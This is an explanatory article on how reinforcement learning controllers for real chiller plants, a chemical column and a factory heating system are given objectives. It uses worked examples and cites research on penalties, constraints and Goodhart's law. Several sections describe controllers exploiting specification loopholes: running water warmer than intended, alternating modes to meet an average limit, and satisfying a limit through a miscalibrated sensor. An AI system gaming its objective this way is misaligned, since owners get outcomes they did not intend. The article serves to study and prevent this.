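# Objectives and unexpected strategies in reinforcement learning controllers that run real plants

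## What a plant controller is asked to do, and how a learned one differs

A plant controller is the equipment and software that keeps an industrial process in the state its owners want by reading sensors and adjusting valves, pumps, fans and motors. Most follow rules and formulas that engineers wrote in advance. A few were made with reinforcement learning (RL), in which engineers chose a number to maximise, called the reward, and a learning program then searched for a strategy that scores well on it. Google had an RL controller cooling its data centres by 2018, and its AI laboratory DeepMind later tried one on two commercial chiller plants with the building-equipment firm Trane. An RL controller has operated two valves on a chemical column in Japan since 2022, and another has run part of the heating system of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany.

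Reinforcement learning controllers sometimes run a plant in ways nobody planned. It is hard to tell whether a strange setting is clever or a mistake without knowing what the plant does, so this section starts with the machinery.

### How a chiller plant moves heat

A large building gains heat from the sun, the outdoor air, lights, computers and the people inside. The rate at which the plant must remove this heat is the load. Engineers measure it in tons, and a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the technical account of the DeepMind and Trane work, describe the route that the heat takes out of a water-cooled plant:

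1. Fans blow warm indoor air across coils full of chilled water. The air becomes cooler and drier, and the water warms up.
2. Pumps return the warmed water to the chiller, a large refrigerating machine. Its compressor drives a cycle that takes heat out of the chilled water and puts it into a separate loop, the condenser water.
3. Other pumps send the condenser water to a cooling tower outdoors, where fans move air through it. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. The rest flows back to the chiller, colder than it left.

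The compressor's power depends on how big a temperature gap it has to push the heat across. Thermodynamics sets a floor,

$$W_{\min} = Q\,\frac{T_{\text{cond}} - T_{\text{chill}}}{T_{\text{chill}}}$$

where $Q$ is the rate of heat removal and the temperatures are those of the condenser water and the chilled water, in kelvin. Take chilled water at 44°F (about 7°C). Lowering the condenser water from 85°F to 60°F (29°C to 16°C) narrows the gap from 41 Fahrenheit degrees to 16, and the floor drops by 61 per cent. Real chillers use a good deal more than the floor, but they follow its slope. FacilitiesNet, a trade site for building managers, gives figures for a chiller at half load: 0.57 kilowatts per ton with condenser water at 85°F and 0.25 at 60°F, a fall of 56 per cent.

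Colder condenser water costs fan power, though, because the tower has to move more air to produce it. There is also a hard stop. A tower cools by evaporation, so it cannot bring the water below the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads in moving air. Huang, Zuo and Sohn (2017), in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants*, therefore treat the choice as one of minimising a sum:

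$$\min_{T_{\text{set}}} \int_{t_0}^{t_0+\Delta t} \big(P_{\text{chiller}}(t) + P_{\text{tower}}(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $T_{\text{set}}$ is the target temperature for the condenser water. Running the fans faster reduces total energy use as long as the chiller saves more energy than the fans add, and the point where this stops being true depends on the weather and the load. On a hot, humid day, the fans can reach full speed at a certain target, and lowering the target further then doesn't change the total.

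Plants usually handle all this with a rule of thumb. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* recommends a condenser water temperature target at least 5°F above wet-bulb temperature, to avoid excessive fan power, with a lower limit of 65°F for chillers made before 1999 and 55°F for newer ones. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.16 Condenser Water Temperature Reset Controls Acceptance*, a California energy code testing guide, gives 7°F above wet-bulb as an example. It also describes a "horseshoe" rule, in which the target is high at the lowest and highest loads and lower in between. These rules account for the main effect but leave out most others. Choosing how many chillers to run is a similar problem. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers drew more power than one at a load of around 200 tons, but less at 800.

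### The distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point. Heat at the bottom turns part of the mixture into vapour. The component that boils more easily rises and leaves near the top, while the other runs down and collects as liquid. The separation is delicate when the boiling points are close, as they are in the column at Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR when the first RL test ran there, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Yokogawa, the automation firm that built the controller, describes what the operators had to balance in a customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*. Swings in the liquid level harm the purity. Waste heat from elsewhere can drive the column, but any shortage has to be made up with steam, which costs money. Rain or a sudden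 change in air temperature disturbs the whole process at once. The operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), trade coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

### Layers of control

Both kinds of plant divide control into layers. At the bottom, local loops each hold one quantity at a target value, the setpoint. The usual method is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. If $e(t)$ is the setpoint minus the measured value, the loop sends its valve or motor the command

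$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop reacts to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. In the plant that Huang and colleagues studied, one such loop adjusts the speed of the tower fans until the condenser water leaves the tower at its setpoint temperature. A higher control layer decides what that setpoint should be.

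This is the supervisory layer. In a chiller plant it is usually a sequence of operations, the written rules for which machines run and at what setpoints. In a chemical plant it may be an operator at a screen, or advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model of the process to feed setpoints to the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022), announcing the first test at Yokkaichi, reported that PID struggles with several disturbances at once or frequent changes of target, and that APC struggles with rapid vaporisation and major changes in raw material. In those conditions experienced operators switch the automation off and work the valves themselves.

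Safety systems are separate from both layers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes alarms, which alert an operator, from trips and interlocks, which act automatically. A trip detects that the process has left its safe range and brings it to a safe state. An interlock blocks a command that might start a hazard, whether a person or a controller issued it. HSE wants these protections to be sufficiently independent of the control system, since one faulty sensor or power supply could otherwise disable both. An operator responding to alarms is not a strong substitute for them. HSE's guidance assumes that even in a well-designed system, a person fails to respond correctly about one time in ten, and one in a hundred at the very best.

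This arrangement is a great help with a learned controller, because engineers do not have to prove that it will never issue a bad command if trips and interlocks can stop the dangerous consequences. But those devices guard against hazards, so a controller may waste energy, wear out a pump or make off-spec product (product that fails its quality limits) without ever setting one off.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and cooling control, lists four ways to add RL to this structure. RL can tune the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ of an existing loop, replace the loop, work alongside a planner that uses a model of the plant, or choose setpoints and schedules. The physical loop stays the same in every case. In the Trane plants, the RL controller chose setpoints and the number of machines to run.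 The Darmstadt controller, described in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), also works at the supervisory level. Its commands overwrite the factory's rules, while local control still handles pumps, valves and temperatures. The Yokkaichi controller sets the valves directly.

All three can fall back on the conventional controller. In Darmstadt this happens automatically if the temperature in a buffer tank leaves a fixed range (45 to 85°C when the factory is in production), and the rules stay in control until it comes back. At the Trane plants the rules resumed if the RL controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command, and either company could also switch the RL controller off by hand.

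### What reinforcement learning changes

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, define the method as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody gives the learner the correct actions. It has to find out which ones pay by trying them. The vocabulary is small, and the first Trane plant illustrates it:

- The *state* is the information available at the moment of choice. Here it was 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, refreshed every five minutes.
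- An *action* is one set of commands. Here it had 12 parts, among them the chillers' water temperatures, the cooling tower temperature and the number of pumps.
- The *reward* was the negative of the energy that the chiller plant used in those five minutes, so less energy meant a higher score.
- The *policy* is the strategy itself, a mapping from states to actions. Here it was a search. Neural networks predicted the results of up to 100,000 candidate actions, the software discarded those likely to break a limit, and it then usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Five per cent of the time it tried some other promising action, in order to learn.
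- The *horizon* is how far ahead the rewards count. Here the predictions reached 15 minutes.

Many RL designs set no fixed end to the period they optimise over. They maximise $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. The Darmstadt controller learned this way, with a step of three minutes. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 (an illustrative value), a saving made a day later, after 480 steps, would count for less than a hundredth of the same saving now. This matters a lot in a factory where the electricity price varies over the day.

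A controller's specification consists of its reward, horizon, permitted actions and constraints (limits it must respect whatever the reward). A written rule prescribes an action, such as holding the tower water 7°F above wet-bulb, while a specification only defines what counts as a good result. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, never how to achieve it. The controller may then find a better method than the designers had, or it may exploit a specification gap, a difference between what the specification contains and what the owners want.

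### Simulated and deployed controllers

An RL controller is deployed when its commands reach real equipment, and much of the research stops before that point. Lademann and colleagues found that most studies of RL for industrial energy systems tested it only in simulation. Even a case study of a real plant may rely on simulation. Huang and colleagues, whose method is not RL, modelled an actual chiller plant in Washington, D.C., simulated it offline with historical load and weather data, and estimated savings of up to 9.67 per cent of the yearly energy used by the chillers and towers.

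Controllers often perform worse on a real plant than in simulation, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap. The Darmstadt controller beat rule-based control on operating cost in simulation but did slightly worse on the real heating system. Real plants also change over time. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once after a cleaning, and temperature sensors that drift until someone recalibrates them.

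Between simulation and deployment, a controller may go through a human-in-the-loop phase, in which it recommends actions and a person decides whether to carry them out. At Yokkaichi this phase lasted six months, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. This phase tests the controller on live readings from the real process, but the strategies that worry operators most are the least likely to be tried on the plant.

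### Three kinds of unexpected strategy

An unexpected strategy is any way of running a plant, good or bad, that its operators or designers did not foresee. For example, operators at Yokkaichi saw valve movements they had not thought of, and engineers on the Trane and Darmstadt projects found patterns quite unlike those the rules produced. It helps to sort these strategies by cause, because the right response depends on the cause.

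An *untried improvement* is sound engineering that the operators had not attempted. At one Trane plant, the conventional rules kept the condenser water setpoint fixed. The RL controller chose lower setpoints on average, which increased the work of the tower fans but reduced that of the chillers, and total power fell. Physics explains the saving, and engineers could write a version of this strategy into the conventional rules.

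A *loophole* is behaviour that meets the written objective but misses its purpose. Sutton and Barto's example is a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may learn to take them even if it loses the game. If a cooling plant's reward is the negative of its energy use and there are no constraints, the best strategy is to turn everything off. Designers would easily catch this, but smaller loopholes are harder to see because a limit on water temperature is only a proxy for the comfort of people several floors away. Fixing a loophole requires changing the specification, since more training does not remove it and may make it worse.

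A *shortfall* is poor behaviour that comes from limited training or information. A better strategy would have scored higher on the same reward, but the controller did not find it or lacked the sensor readings to recognise it. More data, a better simulator or an extra sensor may help.

One way to tell a loophole from a shortfall is to ask what a perfectly trained and fully informed controller would do under the same specification. If it would still do the odd thing, and the owners object, the specification is at fault. In practice, both can contribute. The Darmstadt controller kept its heat store permanently active, switching it between charging and discharging, and left one of two combined heat and power units idle. This steadied the system but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs, which suggests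 a shortfall, and also the reward weights and discount factor, which are part of the specification.

An apparent improvement can depend on the accuracy of a sensor that nobody has checked. At one of the Trane plants, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F according to a master sensor in the common pipe. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, and the RL controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the master sensor is accurate. If the master sensor read low instead, the same setting would send out water that was too warm while the recorded temperature met the limit. Only a separate thermometer could distinguish the two cases.

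## What the mathematics says about rewards, penalties and limits

Plant owners usually want several things at once, such as low energy use, steady quality and machines that last, but an RL controller maximises a single number. Designers have two main ways to turn these goals into that number. They can give each goal a weight and add everything up, or they can maximise one quantity and set limits on the rest.

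Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect, for instance the negative of the energy used, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be the expected total of some other cost, such as degrees of overheating. The weighted sum is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi)$$

where the designer picks the weight $w$. The constrained form, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, is

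$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where the designer picks the limit $d$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ connects the two, by moving the limit into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

The policy does not affect $\lambda d$, so for any fixed $\lambda$ this reduces to a weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. The multiplier that solves the problem is the extra reward the controller could get, per unit of loosening, if the designer loosened the limit slightly. It is zero when the limit makes no difference.

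### A worked example

Take an invented plant that draws 200 kilowatts (kW) when it supplies chilled water at 42°F. Its owners do not want the water to go above 45°F. Warmer water makes the compressor's job easier, but pumps and fans then have to move more water and air to carry the same heat, so each further degree saves less than the last. If $x$ is the number of degrees above 42, let the power be

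$$P(x) = 200 - 12x + x^2$$

The first degree saves 11 kW, and the next five save 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 kW. A controller that stays within the limit stops at $x = 3$, which is 45°F and 173 kW. The Lagrange multiplier is the slope of the curve there, $12 - 2 \times 3 = 6$ kW per degree.

If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of $w$ for each degree above 45, the controller minimises $P(x) + w \max(0, x - 3)$. Above the limit, warming slightly further reduces $P$ by $12 - 2x$ per degree and adds $w$ per degree to the penalty, so the optimum is where these are equal, at $x = 6 - w/2$. This is above the limit of $x = 3$ whenever $w$ is below 6.

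| Penalty per degree (kW) | Best water temperature | Power (kW) | Penalty paid (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48°F | 164 | 0 | 164 |
| 2 | 47°F | 165 | 4 | 169 |
| 4 | 46°F | 168 | 4 | 172 |
| 6 | 45°F | 173 | 0 | 173 |
| 10 | 45°F | 173 | 0 | 173 |

With a penalty of 4, the best strategy is a loophole in which the plant runs at 46°F all the time, because this saves 5 in electricity and adds only 4 in penalties.

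Control engineers call a penalty exact if it is high enough that the controller keeps the limit whenever it can. For this, the penalty must exceed the multiplier. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), on controllers that have to stay inside road boundaries, takes this condition from *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, by Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000). The multiplier changes with the weather and the load. If the same plant follows $P(x) = 300 - 24x + 2x^2$ on a hot afternoon, the slope at the limit, and so the multiplier, is now 12. A penalty of 8, which was safe on the mild day, makes 46°F the optimum again, because power plus penalty comes to 244 kW there and 246 kW at 45°F.

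A fixed penalty weight has to exceed the largest multiplier that the plant will ever produce. According to *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015), which deals with controllers that plan ahead using a model, that multiplier is not straightforward to compute, and a designer may have to settle for a cautious estimate. If the weight is too large, changes in the original objective become too small for the optimiser to resolve numerically. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* instead rescales the objective, which keeps the multipliers bounded.

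Whether the optimum stays within the limit also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the overshoot, the optimum in the mild-weather example is $x = 3 + 3/(1+w)$, which is above the limit for every finite weight $w$. At $w = 10$, the water is about a quarter of a degree too warm. If the penalty is the same for any breach, the limit holds only when the penalty is at least 9 kW, the difference between 173 and 164 kW. With a smaller penalty, the optimum is 48°F, because exceeding the limit by three degrees adds the same penalty as exceeding it by one.

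Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, object to fixed weights for the more practical reason that a weight has no meaning on its own. Anyone can compare a limit of 45°F with the plant's log, but nobody can tell from a weight of 6 what temperature will result. Designers therefore find weights by trial and error. In one of the paper's examples, which required removing at least half of a network's parameters, the search took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the limit directly needs one. Weights also make accountability harder, because lowering a weight from 6 to 4 looks like routine tuning, even though here it has the same effect as openly raising the limit from 45 to 46. Ramirez and colleagues accept weights for preferences without a fixed threshold, which include much of what plant owners want, such as less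 wear.

### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

On the smooth curve above, each temperature from 42 to 48°F is the optimum for some price on warmth. But plants also have choices that come in lumps, such as whether to start another chiller. Suppose that a plant has three modes:

- cold: 42°F at 300 kW
- middle: 45°F at 260 kW
- warm: 48°F at 200 kW

With a limit of 45°F, the middle mode is best. If a penalty of $w$ per degree of water temperature replaces the limit, the middle mode beats the cold one only if $3w < 40$, so $w$ must be under 13.3. It beats the warm one only if $3w > 60$, so $w$ must be over 20. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle mode is never the best choice under this penalty.

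Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth version, which minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. The solution is $\arcsin \epsilon$, but the weighted sum returns $\pi/2$ for every weight below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which gives up far more of the objective than the limit requires. Penalising only the degrees above 45 fixes the three-mode example as long as $w$ is over 20, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of that type from their criticism.

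*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a constrained reinforcement learning problem has the same optimal value as the version that replaces its limits with optimally weighted penalties, even though the problem is not convex. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with some margin. It relies on the fact that, for any two policies, some third policy can achieve any weighted average of their expected totals. In the three-mode plant, a controller that spends half its time in the cold mode and half in the warm one averages 45°F and 250 kW, which is 10 kW less than the middle mode uses.

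This meets the limit, because $J_C(\pi) \le d$ restricts only the total, not the temperature at any given moment. But the water is three degrees too warm half the time, which is surely not what the owners meant. They could count only the overshoot and set the limit to zero, but then no policy can total less than the limit, so the theorem no longer applies. Or the software can check each action before sending it, as it did at the Trane plants.

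A fixed weight cannot reliably produce the mixture either. At $w = 16.7$ the cold and warm modes tie, so the controller has no reason to split its time equally between them. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an ordinary RL problem always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state, while a constrained problem may need a policy that randomises. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a small example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and otherwise as much as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of rewards can ensure that the agent learns to do this. They instead keep adjusting the weight on each requirement during operation, raising it when the agent falls short and lowering it when there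 is slack, and give the policy the current weights as an input. They proved that the requirements then hold in the long run and that the main reward comes close to the optimum.

On a real chiller plant, this remedy could mean switching modes for as long as the plant runs. Frequent starts wear machines out, and none of the formulas so far includes a term for wear.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

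*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective covers only some of the things people care about. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A robot changes the world step by step to increase an objective that includes only $J < L$ of these attributes.

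The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled with some unmentioned attribute still above its minimum. The robot could then reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process had not settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions that make it a disaster. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. People's welfare then ends up below any level one chooses, however the robot optimises.

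For example, a plant may be able to get rid of heat either by evaporating water in a tower or by using a dry cooler with bigger fans. If the reward counts only electricity, the optimum is to evaporate water whenever this saves any electricity, whatever the water costs. The result is weaker in real plants for two reasons. First, trips, interlocks and local loops set minimum levels for many things that the reward ignores, so these often can't fall very far. Second, the model assumes that giving up an unmentioned good always frees resources for a mentioned one, which is sometimes false. Running one pump instead of two, for instance, can reduce both electricity use and wear, and then leaving wear out of the reward does no harm.

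The paper proposes two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from its objective exactly as it was, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that point. This works only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly between revisions. Without the assumption about waste, the only strategy safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

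Later papers study how the damage grows with optimisation, formalising Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the true reward commonly rises and then falls as training increases a proxy reward. It derives a rule for when to stop training, but the rule requires a bound on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and stopping early can also lose real gains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on general-purpose AI, argues that optimisation will accept arbitrarily large losses in features the proxy omits for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the designers have supplied an astronomical amount of information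 about what they want. It also shows that a proxy can be useful to an agent whose capabilities are limited enough. A plant controller that can move a dozen setpoints within fixed ranges looks much more like the limited agent.

There is also small-scale experimental evidence. In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a laboratory device in which two motors tilt a beam to a target angle. The reward was the negative of the error in the angle. With an improved training set-up, the controllers tracked the target to within 3.05° on average, but they applied 21.5 volts out of a possible 24, swinging between extremes. Adding a small penalty for fluctuation in the voltage over each second cut the voltage to 4.3 and left the average error almost unchanged at 3.08°. Training had produced the violent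 strategy because the original reward gave no advantage to a gentler one that was about as accurate.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a controller from scratch on the physical device, with the penalty in place, and it reached an error of 3.6° using 3.9 volts. They did not measure wear, but they expect large, abrupt commands to overheat and damage motors. A low voltage does not prove that a strategy is good. Their original set-up used only 2.8 volts but missed the target by 6.9°, possibly because the controllers were doing almost nothing.

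Using separate agents for slow and fast decisions is an alternative to penalizing wear. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* does this for industrial cooling because some machines can change state only every few hours, and an RL controller may not learn to run them realistically without a lot of work on the reward. The study reports energy savings over the baseline controllers in simulation.

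### Costs that arrive late

Discounting can make a later cost or saving too small to affect a controller's choice, even when the reward includes it. Suppose that charging a heat store costs €10 now and saves €15 after $n$ steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, charging raises the discounted return only if $15\gamma^n > 10$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this means 40 steps at most, or two hours if a step lasts three minutes. With the same step length, charging at night for use twelve hours later would need $\gamma$ above about 0.9983. If an engineer shortens the step to one minute but keeps $\gamma$ at 0.99, the limit falls from two hours to 40 minutes. Reading the reward formula will not reveal the problem, because the formula is the same in every case.

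Long horizons make learning harder, so designers cannot just set $\gamma$ as close to 1 as possible. When a neural network approximates a policy with error $\epsilon$, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error in the plant's long-run behaviour by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9983 raises this bound from 100 to nearly 600 times $\epsilon$. Forecasts also get worse further into the future. Lademann and colleagues recommend that an industrial energy controller look far enough ahead to capture at least the daily cycle of electricity prices, and that designers also consider the weekly pattern of factory demand. They admit, however, that uncertainty about the future is a reason to favour the near term. Maximising the average reward per step would avoid the short-sightedness that discounting causes, but they consider this approach still largely unexplored.

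A fixed horizon ignores everything beyond it, while a discount gradually reduces the weight of later effects. If a controller predicts only 15 minutes ahead, as at the Trane plants, it can save energy in a way that slowly warms the building without counting the warming until it falls within those 15 minutes. Training in fixed-length episodes has a similar effect near the end of each episode. Unless the reward gives credit for heat left in the tank, the best policy is to use up that heat before the episode ends.

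### Limits on a sensor

A limit in software applies only to a reading, which is why the accuracy of the master sensor mattered at the Trane plant. In the worked example, suppose the temperature sensor reads one degree low. A cautious operator who keeps the reading at 42°F sends out water at 43°F, within the 45°F limit. The constrained optimum has the reading at exactly 45°F, so the water is at 46°F. An optimiser uses up any margin that takes energy to maintain, so whenever the multiplier is above zero, a sensor that reads low puts the water over the limit by the full error. Engineers can restore the margin by setting the limit at 44°F, which uses 7 kW more in this example. The multiplier of 6 gives a quick estimate of that increase.

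Even when sensors are well calibrated, supply water temperature is a decent guide to comfort only while the pumps deliver their usual flow. A controller that also reduces the flow could hold the supply water at 45°F while the farthest rooms get warmer. In other cases, there are too few sensors to determine the quantity accurately. The heat stores in Darmstadt have three temperature sensors each, and the water inside forms layers, so Lademann and colleagues could not accurately determine how much heat a store held.

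### Checking a reward before training

Designers can test a reward on paper before any controller learns from it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks and tried them on rewards from 19 research papers about self-driving cars. Put as questions for a plant, they are:

1. Does the reward pay for a way of working, when it should pay only for results?
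2. Does it ever prefer a day that everyone would call worse?
3. How much risk does it accept?
4. Does it explicitly encourage some bad habit that has shown up in a trained controller?
5. Which results does it leave out?
6. Does it count anything twice?
7. Did the designers tune it until the controller looked good?
8. Have they written down the whole problem, including the discount factor and the length of a step?

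For the preference check, the team compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher.

The same check works on the invented chiller plant, whose owners prefer an hour at 45°F to an hour at 46°F. The reward favors the hour with the lower total of power and penalty. On the mild day, a penalty of 4 kW per degree gives totals of 173 at 45°F and 172 at 46°F, so the reward favors the wrong hour. Raising the penalty to 8 corrects this on the mild day, with totals of 173 and 176, but not on the hot afternoon, when they are 246 and 244. A designer therefore has to run the comparison at the extremes of weather and load, which takes minutes with a calculator and far longer with a trained controller.

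The check on risk is more demanding. It takes a safe option $B$ and a gamble that ends either well ($C$) or badly ($A$), and looks for the probability $p$ of a good ending at which the reward is indifferent:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where $G$ is the total reward. Suppose that water at 42°F is always safe and costs 200 kW. Running at 45°F costs 173 kW, but a sudden surge in load can push the water to 50°F for the hour, five degrees over the limit. With a penalty of 8, that bad hour costs $173 + 5 \times 8 = 213$. The reward is indifferent at $p = 0.325$, so it would accept a surge in two hours out of three. If the owners can tolerate one bad hour in a hundred, the penalty has to be 540 per degree, which is 90 times the threshold from the worked example. That threshold assumed a plant with no surprises.

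Self-driving research also did badly on this check. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. They also discuss the objection that a very high penalty may teach an inexperienced controller to do nothing. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

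The check for loopholes compares the reward for a record of the odd behaviour with the reward for a copy edited as little as possible to remove the oddity. If the odd version scores higher, the behaviour is a loophole and the reward is at fault. If the edited version does, the behaviour is a shortfall caused by the training or the information. In the three-mode plant, alternating between cold and warm uses 250 kW and the steady middle mode uses 260 kW, so alternating is a loophole under a limit on the average. On a real plant, a model has to predict what would have happened in the edited version, so the result depends on the model's accuracy.

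Tuning a reward until the controller behaves as intended is very common. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done it. The risk is that the reward then suits only the learning algorithm, training length and test conditions used during tuning, and its effect elsewhere is unknown. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning when designers are adjusting extra rewards that they keep separate and use only to speed up learning, or when watching the controller has changed the designers' minds about what they want.

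None of this mathematics shows how often plant controllers go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, for example, assumes a trade-off between the goods an objective mentions and those it omits, but whether energy trades off against wear at a given plant has to be measured. The multiplier at a limit also depends on the plant's power curve in all weather conditions. The existing failure counts come from research on driving, where a reward has to deal with collisions and no sequence of operations is available to take over. The way to learn how often chiller plants or distillation columns have these problems is to examine the objectives engineers wrote for them and what the controllers then did.

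## How deployed plants wrote their objectives

Few companies publish what their plant controllers maximise. The fullest record is for BCOOLER, the controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran on the two Trane plants. Luo and colleagues describe its reward, the commands it could give, the form of its limits, and how those limits changed once it was running.

### Energy in the reward, the rest in the limits

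Each site has a facility configuration, which describes in software the sensors the controller reads, the commands it can give, the quantity it minimises and the limits it must respect. That quantity is the chiller plant's energy use, and the reward does not include comfort, safety or wear.

The software learns to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, with every step counting equally. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed window to a discount factor partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. A manager can judge, for example, whether 15 minutes is long enough.

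The managers' other requirements became 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. A simple action constraint keeps one chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F, and the software can guarantee this by never sending a higher number. An observation constraint, such as the 45°F limit on the supply water, applies to the highest reading over the coming minutes. Weather and load also affect that reading, so the software can only predict whether a command will meet the limit.

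Some limits were much more complicated. One had this form:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are sensor readings or values that the facility manager chose. The formula is in the form of a sliding schedule. As an invented example, suppose that $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, that the schedule falls from 50°F when it is 60°F outside to 44°F when it is 80°F, and that $h_3$ is 52°F. The water may then reach 52°F when it is 60°F outside, 50°F when it is 70°F and 47°F when it is 80°F. A manager would probably say that the water can run warmer in cool weather, within about three degrees of the usual setting.

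### From ten million commands to one

BCOOLER has one minute to choose each command. Even with four values for each adjustable temperature, flow or pressure, there are around 10 million combinations. The software builds the combinations one part at a time and drops a partial combination as soon as it breaks an action constraint. It samples mostly values close to the previous command, plus a few further away so it can still make large changes. This leaves about 100,000 candidates.

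Ten neural networks then predict the results of each candidate. They have the same design and the same training data, but they start from different random values and receive the data in a different order. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. Let $\mu$ be the average prediction for a limited reading, $\sigma$ the standard deviation across the networks and $u$ the upper limit. A candidate survives only if

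$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

for all the observation constraints, with $\alpha = 1$. Of the survivors, the software normally takes the one with the lowest value of $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and spread of the power predictions. The table shows how this works for four invented candidates and a limit of 45°F.

| Candidate | Warmest supply water (°F) | Plus uncertainty | Power (kW) | Plus uncertainty |
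|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.9 ± 0.3 | 45.2 (rejected) | 160 ± 3 | not compared |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.2 | 44.7 | 166 ± 8 | 174 |
| C | 44.2 ± 0.2 | 44.4 | 170 ± 2 | 172 (chosen) |
| D | 43.0 ± 0.1 | 43.1 | 180 ± 1 | 181 |

The software rejects A because its predicted temperature is within the limit by less than the uncertainty. B has a lower predicted power than C, but the networks' predictions for B differ too much.

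When the software explores, about 14 times a day, it subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power. B then scores 158 and becomes the most likely choice, but candidate A is still excluded.

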